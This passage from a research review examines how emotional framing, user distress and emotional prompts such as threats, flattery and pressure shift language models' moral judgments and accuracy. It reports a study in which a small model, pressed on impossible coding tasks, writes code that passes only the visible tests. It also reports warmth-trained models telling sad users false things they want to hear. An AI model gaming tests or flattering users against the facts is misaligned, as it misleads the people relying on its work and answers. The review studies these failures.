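People therefore seem to respond more than models to suffering and personal ties, and slightly less to a stated benefit. This may be partly because the instructions told people to go with their gut feeling. The human figures are also imprecise, and their 95% interval for vivid suffering (4 to 18 points) includes the models' average. The two columns are also based on different numbers of dilemmas.

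A model could match people's average shift but shift on different dilemmas than people do. To check this, the researchers correlated each model's emotional shifts with people's across the 20 dilemmas. The correlations ranged from −0.33 for Qwen3 4B to 0.61 for OpenHermes 2.5, a small model built on Mistral 7B, and the median was about 0.14. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation needs to be about 0.45 for us to confidently tell it from zero, and only two of the 22 models reached that level.

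Some of this mismatch is probably noise in the survey. Only about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, so chance alone would give the measured human shifts a standard deviation of about 12 points, and the actual figure was about 15. Even a model that reacted exactly as people do would not have matched the measured shifts closely. The survey shows that vivid suffering shifts people's judgments on average, but it is too small to establish which dilemmas produce the largest shifts.

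### Would any extra text have done the same?

The researchers did not test a version of the dilemmas with irrelevant text added. The emotional versions were about 12 words longer than the originals, and the extra length alone might make a model's answers more random. Because models broke the rule in only about 39% of answers to the original dilemmas, a drift towards 50% would look like a greater willingness to break it. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since a line fitted across the 22 models implies that a model starting at 50% would still have moved about 5 percentage points towards breaking the rule.

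Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran the kind of control missing here. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B decide who was at fault in 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole?, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Verdicts also changed about 8.3% of the time when the same question was repeated, so the edits had no detectable effect. Extra words alone are therefore unlikely to have caused the shifts in the dilemmas, although the task and most of the models were different.

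Other changes that added no moral facts did matter. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the posts from another point of view, 24.3% of verdicts changed. On a smaller set of posts, 22.8% changed when the model had to explain itself before giving its verdict instead of afterwards. The verdicts didn't all change in the same direction, so we can't compare these percentages directly with an average shift of 6 points. But they show that a model's verdict can depend as much on how someone tells the story or asks the question as on the story's emotional content.

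Testing models with irrelevant text would not show whether the emotional details were themselves relevant. Screams on a recording suggest that the gang is hurting the hostages now, and sleepless nights are themselves a harm. A model that changes its answer may be responding to the vividness of the description or to evidence that the situation is worse than it first seemed. Only the first would be affective framing. Separating the two would require describing the same injuries plainly in one version and vividly in the other. That experiment would still not show how much suffering ought to count.

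### The feelings of the person who acts

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, varied the emotions of the person acting rather than those of the victims. They started with 4,678 situations from the same Reddit forum, all of which people tend to disagree about. In one, somebody buys a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting a dog from a shelter. GPT-5.1 rewrote each situation twice, once with a positive emotion and once with a negative one, so the puppy's buyer was "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other.

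The rewrites used templates such as "Feeling [emotion], I...", "Out of [emotion], I..." and "In my [emotion], I...", or put an adverb such as "angrily" before the act. GPT-5.1 chose each emotion from a list of six positive ones (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride and relief) or six negative ones (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse and sadness). Seven models then rated the original and both new versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

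Saim and Jiang also tested 1,008 claims about what people deserve or may expect, arranged in groups of four. In one group, a woman says she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. Two versions give a reasonable ground, such as their anniversary, and two give an unreasonable one, such as that she cheated on him. They paired all four versions in a group with the same emotion. The table shows how far each emotion moved the ratings of the Reddit situations, and how often it reversed the order of the reasonable and unreasonable claims.

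| Model | Change in rating, positive emotion | Change in rating, negative emotion | Order reversed, positive / negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
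| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

Ratings of the happy and unhappy versions of an act differ by more than two points on a seven-point scale for Qwen3 8B and by about a third of a point for GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 Flash rated acts slightly lower with either kind of emotion. GPT-OSS-20B and the two small models with the largest changes reversed the order of claims most often.

Suppose a model rates the reasonable claims in a group 5.5 on average and the unreasonable ones 3.0, a gap of 2.5 points. If a negative emotion moves these averages to 4.0 and 4.5, the gap becomes −0.5, a reversal in which the model now finds the unreasonable claims more acceptable. But Saim and Jiang's formula counts any change in the sign of the gap, including a fall to zero and cases where the emotion corrects an order the model had wrong. They also don't report how often the order would change if they just repeated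 the questions, so reversal rates of 3 or 4% could easily be noise, although that is less likely for rates near 20%.

### Why remorse helps and relief hurts

Some emotions had the opposite effect from what their pleasantness would predict. Adding remorse to an act generally raised its rating, while adding relief often lowered it. Saim and Jiang suggest that a remorseful person acknowledges a wrong and so invites forgiveness, whereas relief implies that the person expected to get into trouble. Excluding these two emotions makes the overall pattern clearer, with the average change for negative emotions moving from +0.15 to −0.38 for Qwen3 30B and from −0.24 to −0.47 for GPT-5.1.

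Models may be using the feeling to work out what kind of person is acting and why, since the exceptions suggest they do more than add points for pleasant words and subtract them for unpleasant ones. Some templates encourage this by presenting the feeling as a motive, as in "Out of compassion, I..." or "out of anger". Compassion raised ratings more than any other positive emotion, while anger and disgust lowered them strongly. Many people think motives affect whether an act is wrong, so the experiment doesn't always keep the morally relevant facts the same. "Feeling joy, I..." is a cleaner test, but Saim and Jiang don't separate the results by template.

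The prompt may also have exaggerated the differences. Each model saw the original and both emotional versions together and had to explain how the new versions compared with the original. The instructions were to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added", which may suggest that emotions are supposed to change the ratings. In Bose's experiments, prompts that revealed what the researcher was studying sometimes changed a model's answers dramatically. Showing each version in a separate prompt, without asking for a comparison, would have tested ordinary behaviour better.

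Models may also judge a post by someone who sounds sorry differently from an act labelled with remorse. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added lines such as "I feel like I messed up here" to some Reddit posts, which moved verdicts towards blaming the writer. One explanation is that the writer is admitting wrongdoing as well as expressing a feeling, and the model treats the admission as evidence. Describing someone as "feeling remorse" is a weaker admission of wrongdoing.

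Sounding confident did not help writers either. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the writer by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. When the confident line replaced his closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. So the models don't simply side with whoever sounds most sure of being right, at least when asked for a verdict.

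The effects may be different when people ask for advice as they normally would. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models posts without instructing them to judge, the share of responses that blamed only the writer fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The models mostly offered support and practical suggestions instead. We can therefore infer little from a change in a seven-point rating about what a model would say to the person who bought the puppy.

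### Do people react to these feelings too?

Saim and Jiang report that people did not show the same pattern as the models. Four annotators rated 100 of the situations in all three versions, giving average ratings of 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four rated acts higher with positive emotions and lower with negative ones.

Four people are too few to establish how people in general respond. One annotator raised ratings by 0.85 points when the emotion was negative, and without that annotator the average change falls from +0.25 to about +0.04. The annotators also saw all three versions of each situation, so anyone who noticed that only the mood had changed could choose to ignore it. In Erlandsson's experiments, too, identifying a patient had less influence when people saw the projects side by side.

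The annotators' individual changes give a rough sense of scale, ranging from −0.05 to +0.47 for positive emotions and from −0.26 to +0.85 for negative ones. GPT-5.1's average changes fall inside both ranges, so there is no clear evidence that it differs from people. Qwen3 8B's fall far outside them. Remorse raised all four annotators' ratings, so people may share the models' odd response to it.

This also helps explain why the dilemma survey found that emotion moves people while Saim and Jiang found no consistent effect. In the survey, breaking the rule would help the person who was suffering, so the suffering was a reason to break it. The mood of a person who buys a puppy doesn't clearly count for or against buying it, and people may interpret it differently. The survey also had 132 participants, each of whom saw only one version of a dilemma and couldn't compare it with another. The two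 results are compatible, since people may respond quite consistently to a victim's suffering and much less consistently to the feelings of whoever acts.

The studies also seem to disagree about model size. Among the open models in Contextual MoralChoice, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) moved by 4.6 points on average when suffering was vivid, and larger ones moved by 9.2. Saim and Jiang found that smaller models were generally more sensitive to the actor's mood. Both results might hold if more capable models are better at recognizing that a victim's pain matters and a buyer's joy mostly doesn't. But Contextual MoralChoice included only four larger open models, and GPT-5.1, which is newer than any of them, moved less than Qwen3 8B in both studies. Neither study can show that size itself causes the difference, because models of different sizes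 also differ in their training.

### Does being a victim make someone seem more virtuous?

People tend to think better of someone's character after learning that another person has wronged them. Psychologists call this the virtuous victim effect. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models with a story about a college student, Lucia, whose classmate Ariana borrows her iPad. Ariana returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. The models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point scales, and Liu combined the ratings into one score.

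All five models rated Lucia more favorably when Ariana broke the iPad. Her score rose by 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1, 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.9 for ChatGPT 5 Instant, 1.4 for ChatGPT 5 Thinking and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liu compares this with an average rise of 0.5 points in earlier experiments on people. DeepSeek V3.1 matched that average, and the other four models showed a larger effect.

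The story contains no vivid suffering or expressed emotion, so the result suggests that just presenting someone as a victim can lead a model to judge them more favorably. Alternatively, the accident may make Lucia's generosity easier to notice, because she is now worse off for having lent the iPad. A version in which she hasn't lent it to anyone and a stranger breaks it would help distinguish these explanations.

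Each model's result also comes from only about ten answers to each version of a single story, so the effect might not appear with other victims or harms.

Liu also tested a more serious case, a sexual assault, but the results are hard to interpret. ChatGPT 5 Instant and DeepSeek V3.1 already gave the woman the maximum score of 9 in the version without an assault, so her score could not rise. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable rating of her as a victim. In the human benchmark, people thought less highly of a victim if she had at first consented to intimacy. The two ChatGPT models, the only ones that rated both kinds of victim, showed no such penalty, but they gave both a 9, which could hide a small difference in how they judge the two women.

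### From condemning to punishing

Thinking highly of a victim doesn't necessarily lead to harsher treatment of whoever harmed them. In *Outraged AI*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a game to study punishment directly. One player divides 30 points with another, either equally or unequally, and can keep up to 20. An onlooker with 10 points can then give up zero to nine of them to reduce the divider's earnings to nothing.

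The onlookers were 1,017 people and, for each of four models, 1,017 simulated participants. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt gave each simulated participant the age, gender and psychological test scores of one of the people. Before deciding whether to punish, players rated how good or bad they felt about the division, and how strongly.

The models punished more often than people did, and they punished a split of 16 to 14 nearly as readily as one of 20 to 10. People punished more when the split was more unequal and less when punishing cost more. Cost affected the models less, and GPT-3.5 Turbo even punished more when the cost was higher. The models may have been strict because they had no real points to lose.

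Models also tended to punish more when they reported feeling worse. For unfair splits, with cost held constant, the correlation between feeling worse and punishing was 0.73 for o3-mini, 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 0.19 for people. This doesn't show that feelings caused the punishment, because a model that had learned both to describe unfairness as upsetting and to punish it would produce the same correlation.

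Wu and colleagues therefore ran the game again without asking about feelings. Asking had roughly doubled the odds that people would punish. The increase was about the same for o3-mini and larger for the other three models. The splits and prices were identical in both versions, so the question about feelings changed the models' decisions.

Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the models were using emotions is less certain. Asking how someone feels about a split draws attention to how unfair it is. The model's answer also becomes part of the text it continues from, so a model that has just reported feeling terrible about a split may punish the divider to be consistent. Wu and colleagues tested whether any task would have the same effect by having some players solve a maths problem on the same kind of grid, and found that players who rated their feelings punished more. But they report this comparison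 for 142 people, not for models, so it can't rule out these explanations for the models' behaviour.

### A sympathetic defendant who made no difference

The clearest contrary result comes from *Judge AI*, in which Posner and Saran (2025) had GPT-4o decide an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The file portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

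Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. The defendant's good or bad qualities did influence the human judges, but only "at the margins", according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture by Posner. Precedent did not sway the judges in the same way.

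Posner and Saran then tried several ways to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge, including asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic details but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran describe these attempts in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the model Claude drafted and they lightly edited.

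This result comes from one older model and one case, but it is consistent with the dilemmas, where vivid suffering barely changed models' answers when they had an explicit order. GPT-4o also had a rule to apply, because precedent indicated how the appeal should be decided. Emotional framing may influence models more when nothing in the prompt determines the answer, as in a dilemma between two bad options or a question about whether to buy a puppy. Posner and Saran's experiment can't confirm this, because the law gave guidance in every version.

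The role a prompt assigns may also matter. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) introduces JuryBench, a set of controversial criminal cases in which models play jurors with different backgrounds and are given an emotional statement from the defendant. These statements were "double-edged" and could hurt the defendant as well as help. The simulated jurors tended to stick to their early impressions, and their decisions depended on their ideology and their affinity with the defendant. Since each prompt describes a person to imitate, the verdicts may reflect how the model predicts such people would react to a plea. The same model could still ignore the plea when asked to rule on the law.

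## Do emotional appeals to the model itself change its answers?

Emotional appeals to a model usually change its average accuracy by only a point or two, though threats have lowered accuracy much more in some small models. Answers to individual questions can change a lot, for better or worse. Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with a known right answer, so we can infer little from it about whether an appeal would change whom a model helps.

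In emotional prompting, researchers add an appeal addressed to the model, such as "This is very important to my career", and see whether its answers change. Unlike the hostages' screams or the puppy buyer's remorse, such an appeal contains no information about the people in the case, such as their guilt or need. At most it is a reason to take more care, which might help the model find the right answer but can't change which answer is right. If a plea like this changed whom a model chose to save, the change would be hard to defend as a response to the facts.

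### EmotionPrompt and the best of eleven phrases

Much of the interest in emotional appeals to models comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), who called the technique EmotionPrompt in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They added one of 11 phrases to the end of an ordinary prompt. Some phrases raised the stakes, some expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), and others gave encouragement ("Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence"). They tested six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, on 24 fairly simple tasks and 21 harder ones from a collection called BIG-Bench. They reported relative gains of 8% on the simple tasks and 115% on BIG-Bench.

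Both figures rely on picking the best of the 11 phrases after seeing the scores. Averaged over all the phrases, the gains shrink to about 2% and 61%. The table shows part of the data behind these figures. On BIG-Bench, a score of 0 matches random guessing and 100 matches a human expert.

| Tasks and prompts | No phrase | Average of 11 phrases | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks, no worked examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
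| Simple tasks, five worked examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, prompts written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| BIG-Bench, prompts written by a model | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

The 115% is the average of a 17% gain with prompts written by people and a 213% gain with prompts written by a model. The second gain is large because the model-written prompts scored barely above guessing without a phrase. Even with the best phrase, they scored lower than the human-written prompts did without one.

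Picking the highest-scoring phrase would show a gain even if none of the phrases worked. If scores varied only at random, with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 11 would beat the average by about 3.2 points, roughly the gap in the first row of the table. Some phrases may suit some tasks, but a user with a new task doesn't know which, so the average is a better guide to what an emotional phrase will do. In that first row, the average phrase helped three models and hurt three. ChatGPT rose from 75.2 to 76.9, while GPT-4 fell from 80.8 to 79.0.

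Some of the phrases also contained requests unrelated to emotion. The one that worked best on BIG-Bench mentioned the user's career, but it also asked the model to give a confidence score and briefly explain its reasons. Those requests could have improved the answers without the emotional appeal.

Li and colleagues also had 106 people, mostly students, rate GPT-4's answers to 30 open questions. Emotional phrases raised the ratings for quality, truthfulness and responsibility by 10.9% on average. In one of the two cases where the phrase made the answer worse, GPT-4 was more categorical, using "completely" and "will not" where it had used "generally" and "may even be" in response to the ordinary prompt. Such a change could matter in moral advice even if the recommendation stayed the same.

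In 2024, Wang and colleagues followed this work with NegativePrompt, which used negative phrases based on how people respond to stress. They reported that these also improved performance, according to Saim and Jiang. If both encouragement and stress help, the kind of emotion may matter less than changing the prompt at all.

### Rudeness, flattery and threats

Later studies mostly found smaller effects as they asked more questions. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite. The test had only 50 questions, so the gap was two answers. When Dobariya and Kumar repeated it in February 2026, the scores were 82.6% and 82.2%.

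That repeat was part of a larger study, also called *Mind Your Tone*, in which Dobariya and Kumar (2026) used seven tones to ask four models 570 exam questions from 57 subjects. The flattering version told the model that it was never wrong. The threatening one used lines such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the tones, averaged over ten runs.

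| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Flattery | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 60.5 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 71.2 |

Threats reduced GPT-5-nano's correct answers by about 63 out of 570 and increased Gemini 2.5 Flash's by seven or eight. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that a threat may trigger safety checks in one model and deeper reasoning in another, but they call this speculative. GPT-5-nano may also have sometimes responded to the threat instead of choosing an option, which would count as a wrong answer.

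*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found less sensitivity in GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. It tested them on 1,446 questions from six subjects, with very polite, neutral and very rude wording. The largest effects were in philosophy, where very rude wording lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout by about three points each compared with neutral wording. But only four of the 54 comparisons within subjects were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect in any subject.

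*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested emotional statements that don't insult or threaten the model, placing short sentences such as "I feel like crying over this mess" before questions from six standard tests. The main models were Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy barely changed on most tests, and on medical questions it made little difference whether the user was "afraid" or "extremely afraid". On school maths problems, an emotional sentence at the start never changed a model's score by more than two points. Paraphrasing the problem as well lowered scores by one to eight points, so the wording of the problem mattered more than the added emotion.

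The effects varied most on a test of social reasoning, which asks about people's intentions and reactions. The same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's. Moral questions are more like this test than like arithmetic, so the stability on maths and medicine may not extend to them.

Offers of money differ from emotional appeals because they appeal to self-interest instead of feeling. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), for example, promised GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tips of $1 to $1,000 for a perfect response.

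### Small averages can hide large changes

An average effect near zero can hide changes in individual answers. If an appeal corrects 40 answers and spoils 40 others, accuracy stays the same even though 80 answers changed. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, the first of the Wharton School's Prompting Science reports, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by putting each question from GPQA Diamond, a difficult test, to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 100 times.

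Replacing "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" changed how often GPT-4o answered some questions correctly by up to 60 percentage points. Politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, and the differences balanced out across the whole test.

These swings are too large to be ordinary variation between 100 repeats, but politeness isn't necessarily the cause. The two requests also differ in length and vocabulary, and any rewording might change the answer of a model undecided between two options. Meincke and colleagues would have needed several polite and several commanding versions of each request to isolate the effect of politeness.

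Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that the effect on single questions is partly predictable. They trained a small program, EmotionRL, to choose one of six emotions for each question, and its choices generally did better than the average result from using the same emotion for every question. But a program could beat that average just by learning to avoid the worst emotion for each test.

### Urgency, or permission to cut corners?

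Urgent requests seem to make models' code somewhat worse. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) wrote standard prompts based on eight tactics that people use to influence colleagues, including flattery, rational argument and pressure. They tested five open models on two sets of coding tasks, generating about 180,000 answers. Pressure, which stressed urgency, was associated with code that was less often correct and less secure. According to a meta-analysis they cite, pressure tends to backfire on human workers too.

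However, messages that apply pressure often also give a new instruction. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave the very small Qwen 3.5 0.8B four programming tasks that were impossible under the stated rules, then sent one of eight follow-up messages. The model could honestly say that the task couldn't be done, or dishonestly write code that passed only the tests it had seen. Usman tested each message in 20 runs.

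The model used language suggesting a shortcut in 11 runs after the "pressure" message, 3 after an urgent message about a system failure, 2 after a threat to cut the project, and none after a calm message. But the pressure message included the words "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", which changed the request itself. The urgent message was a better test of emotion, and its effect was much smaller.

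Even the count of 11 may be too high. Usman detected shortcuts by searching for phrases such as "narrow shortcut" and "visible tests". Both appeared in the pressure message, so a model that merely repeated the message would be counted as taking a shortcut. Running the code, which avoids this problem, showed that the model passed all the visible tests but failed hidden ones in three runs after the pressure message, one after a message about senior leaders watching, and none after the other six messages.

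### Traumatic stories and anxiety questionnaires

Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues used whole stories instead of phrases in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025). They gave GPT-4 first-person accounts, each about 300 words long, of traumatic events such as a road accident or a military ambush. After reading one, the model rated statements such as "I am tense" from a questionnaire that measures people's current anxiety. Scores range from 20 to 80, and 45 or more counts as high in people.

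GPT-4 scored 30.8 on average with no story and 67.8 after a traumatic one. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the average was 44.4. Neutral texts raised the score less than any traumatic story did, so length alone doesn't explain the rise.

Ben-Zion and colleagues use the word "anxiety" metaphorically, and GPT-4's questionnaire scores can be explained without assuming it felt anxious. Someone who had just described being ambushed would probably agree with "I am tense", so GPT-4 may have answered as the narrator. The experiment ended with the questionnaire, so it didn't test whether the stories would affect a later decision.

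*Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023) tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude-1, on questions designed to reveal social bias. Short passages came before the questions, some describing something that makes a model anxious and others stating a neutral fact. One question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information.

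In a statistical model that controlled for anxiety scores, anxious passages multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9 compared with no passage, and neutral passages multiplied them by about 2.0. The two effects were indistinguishable, so most of the increase seems to come from having any text before the question. If a language model gave biased answers 20% of the time without a passage, doubling the odds would raise that to 33%.

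Passages that produced higher anxiety scores were associated with slightly more bias, but GPT-4 and Claude-1 didn't show this pattern, perhaps because they had seen the test questions in training. The bias measure is also crude because it counted naming either the grandfather or the grandson as biased, so a model that guessed more often would look more prejudiced even if its guesses went against the stereotype. The study is weak evidence that distressing text makes models treat groups less fairly, and all six models it tested are now old.

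### From accuracy to whom the model would help

Researchers can't tell from a fall in exam scores whom a model would help. A distracting appeal causes errors in an exam, but a choice between two patients has no answer key, so researchers have to check whether the model switches patients. A plea about the user's career favours neither patient, so it could affect the choice only indirectly, for instance by making the model more careful or more accommodating.

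A small study by Patel and Liang (2026), *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, found that positive emotional prompts made answers more accurate and less toxic, but also more sycophantic, meaning that the model more often agreed with the user against the evidence. If this carries over to moral questions, an emotional appeal may mainly push the model's answer toward whatever preference the user has already expressed.

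An appeal can also change how a model delivers advice. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared replies to patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm who feared either a rupture or the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro Thinking opened with empathy in 85% of replies to patients who feared a rupture and 40% of replies to those who feared treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 did so more often for patients who feared treatment (48%) than for those who feared a rupture (28%). These fears are also evidence of what the patient wants, so they aren't purely emotional appeals to the model.

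Two studies from autumn 2026 come closer to testing moral tradeoffs. *DiscernBench* (2026) tested decisions in institutional settings, adding urgency, authority or social pressure to the wording without changing the situation. Decisions were fairly stable when a single model decided directly, but changed more often when several copies of the model with different roles deliberated together.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found that pressure changed which values Qwen3-Max put first. The pattern was similar at three levels of pressure, with an average correlation of 0.84 between them. But the stronger prompts were also stricter about requiring a choice between two options and ruling out compromise. A model that can no longer compromise has to rank its values differently, even if the prompt doesn't sound urgent.

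Neither result isolates the effect of a plea on the choice between people in need, but an adapted version of Lukk's funding task could. Half the prompts would add that the decision is very important to the user's career, and the other half would add an unemotional sentence of the same length. Any consistent difference between the two sets in what each applicant received would be due to the appeal.

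## Do models give way when the user is distressed?

Ordinary models answer factual questions from a sad user about as accurately as the same questions from anyone else. When the subject is the user's own conduct, several models criticise less if the user is lonely or distressed, although the user being happy has much of the same effect. Training models to sound warmer makes them less accurate in general, and some become much less accurate when the user is sad.

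An upset user who asks a question may want comfort, but usually also wants a true answer. A reply can be both gentle and accurate, but people often find this hard, and tell white lies or soften bad news to avoid hurting someone. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) illustrates the conflict with a user who feels down about everything lately and thinks the Earth is flat. An ordinary model replies that the Earth is a sphere. A version trained to be warmer says how sorry it is, then adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" It is fine for a model to speak more kindly to a sad user, so the test is whether its answer changes.

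### Training models to sound like a close friend

Warmth fine-tuning means training a model further on answers rewritten in a warmer, more empathetic style. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies to sound like a close, supportive friend, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

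Each warm model and its original answered four sets of questions, and the warm models made more errors on every set. For example, most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model might remark on "how it can sometimes provide relief", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points in a statistical model that controlled for the question set and the language model.

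The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* and the study's own abstract both give the increase as 10 to 30 points. That range is well above the average and fits only the models and prompts that warmth training affected most.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effect of feelings by adding a personal remark to each question, such as "Today has been difficult" or "I'm in such a great mood!" The gap between warm and original models grew from 7.43 points to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, and narrowed to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no reliable difference.

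In other versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer, for instance that the capital of France is London. The warm models then made 11 points more errors than the originals. The gap was 12.1 points when the user combined a wrong belief with an emotion, compared with 6.8 when the question contained neither. (The 6.8 is a simple average for the same plain questions on which the statistical model estimated 7.43.)

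### Was warmth really the cause?

Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations, including a general loss of ability and a loss of safeguards. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and school maths, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

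The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. But adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The conversations and the training method therefore can't explain the warm models' errors.

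Ibrahim and colleagues also used a system prompt to ask three of the original models to be warm. This had weaker and less consistent effects than training, but accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen2.5 32B and 12 for Llama 3.1 70B when the user stated a wrong belief. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), found that the warm prompt made Llama 3.1 70B less accurate only when agreeing with the user meant giving a wrong answer. The model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 82.5% on plain questions, but fell from 71.9% to 68.2% when the user was both sad and mistaken.

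These checks don't show which part of "warmth" causes the errors. The replies were rewritten to be friendly and informal, but also to reassure and encourage users and validate their feelings. A model trained on thousands of reassuring replies may learn to reassure people when it should correct them. Training on replies that are friendly but don't validate the user might cause fewer errors, and nobody has shown that a friendly tone is harmful by itself.

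### Ordinary models barely bend to sadness on facts

The wider gap under sadness does not by itself show that ordinary models give in to sad users, because the gap would also widen if sadness affected only the warm models. The 2025 version of the study reports each model's accuracy separately, so readers can check whether sadness affected the ordinary models too. The table averages the five models' error rates.

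| What the user's message contained | Wrong answers, original models | Wrong answers, warm models |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 18.7% | 25.4% |
| Sadness | 19.3% | 30.6% |
| A wrong belief | 23.5% | 32.1% |
| Sadness and a wrong belief | 24.2% | 38.9% |

Sadness raised the original models' error rate by 0.6 points, or 0.7 when the user also stated a wrong belief. Both increases could be due to chance. A wrong belief alone raised the error rate by about 5 points, so the original models were somewhat sycophantic, but sadness hardly made them more so.

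For the warm models, sadness added 5 points to the error rate when the user stated no wrong belief and 7 points when the user stated one. Three models account for the 5-point increase. The error rate rose by about 12 points for the warm versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B, and by about 7 for Llama 3.1 70B. The warm GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, did no worse, and the warm Mistral Small's error rate fell by nearly 5 points. Warmth training can therefore lead a model to make more errors when the user is sad, but it doesn't always.

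All five models are now old, and the sad remarks had nothing to do with the questions. The study doesn't test situations that give a model a much stronger reason to offer false hope, such as when a user grieving over a diagnosis asks whether an unproven treatment works.

### Taking the user's side in a conflict

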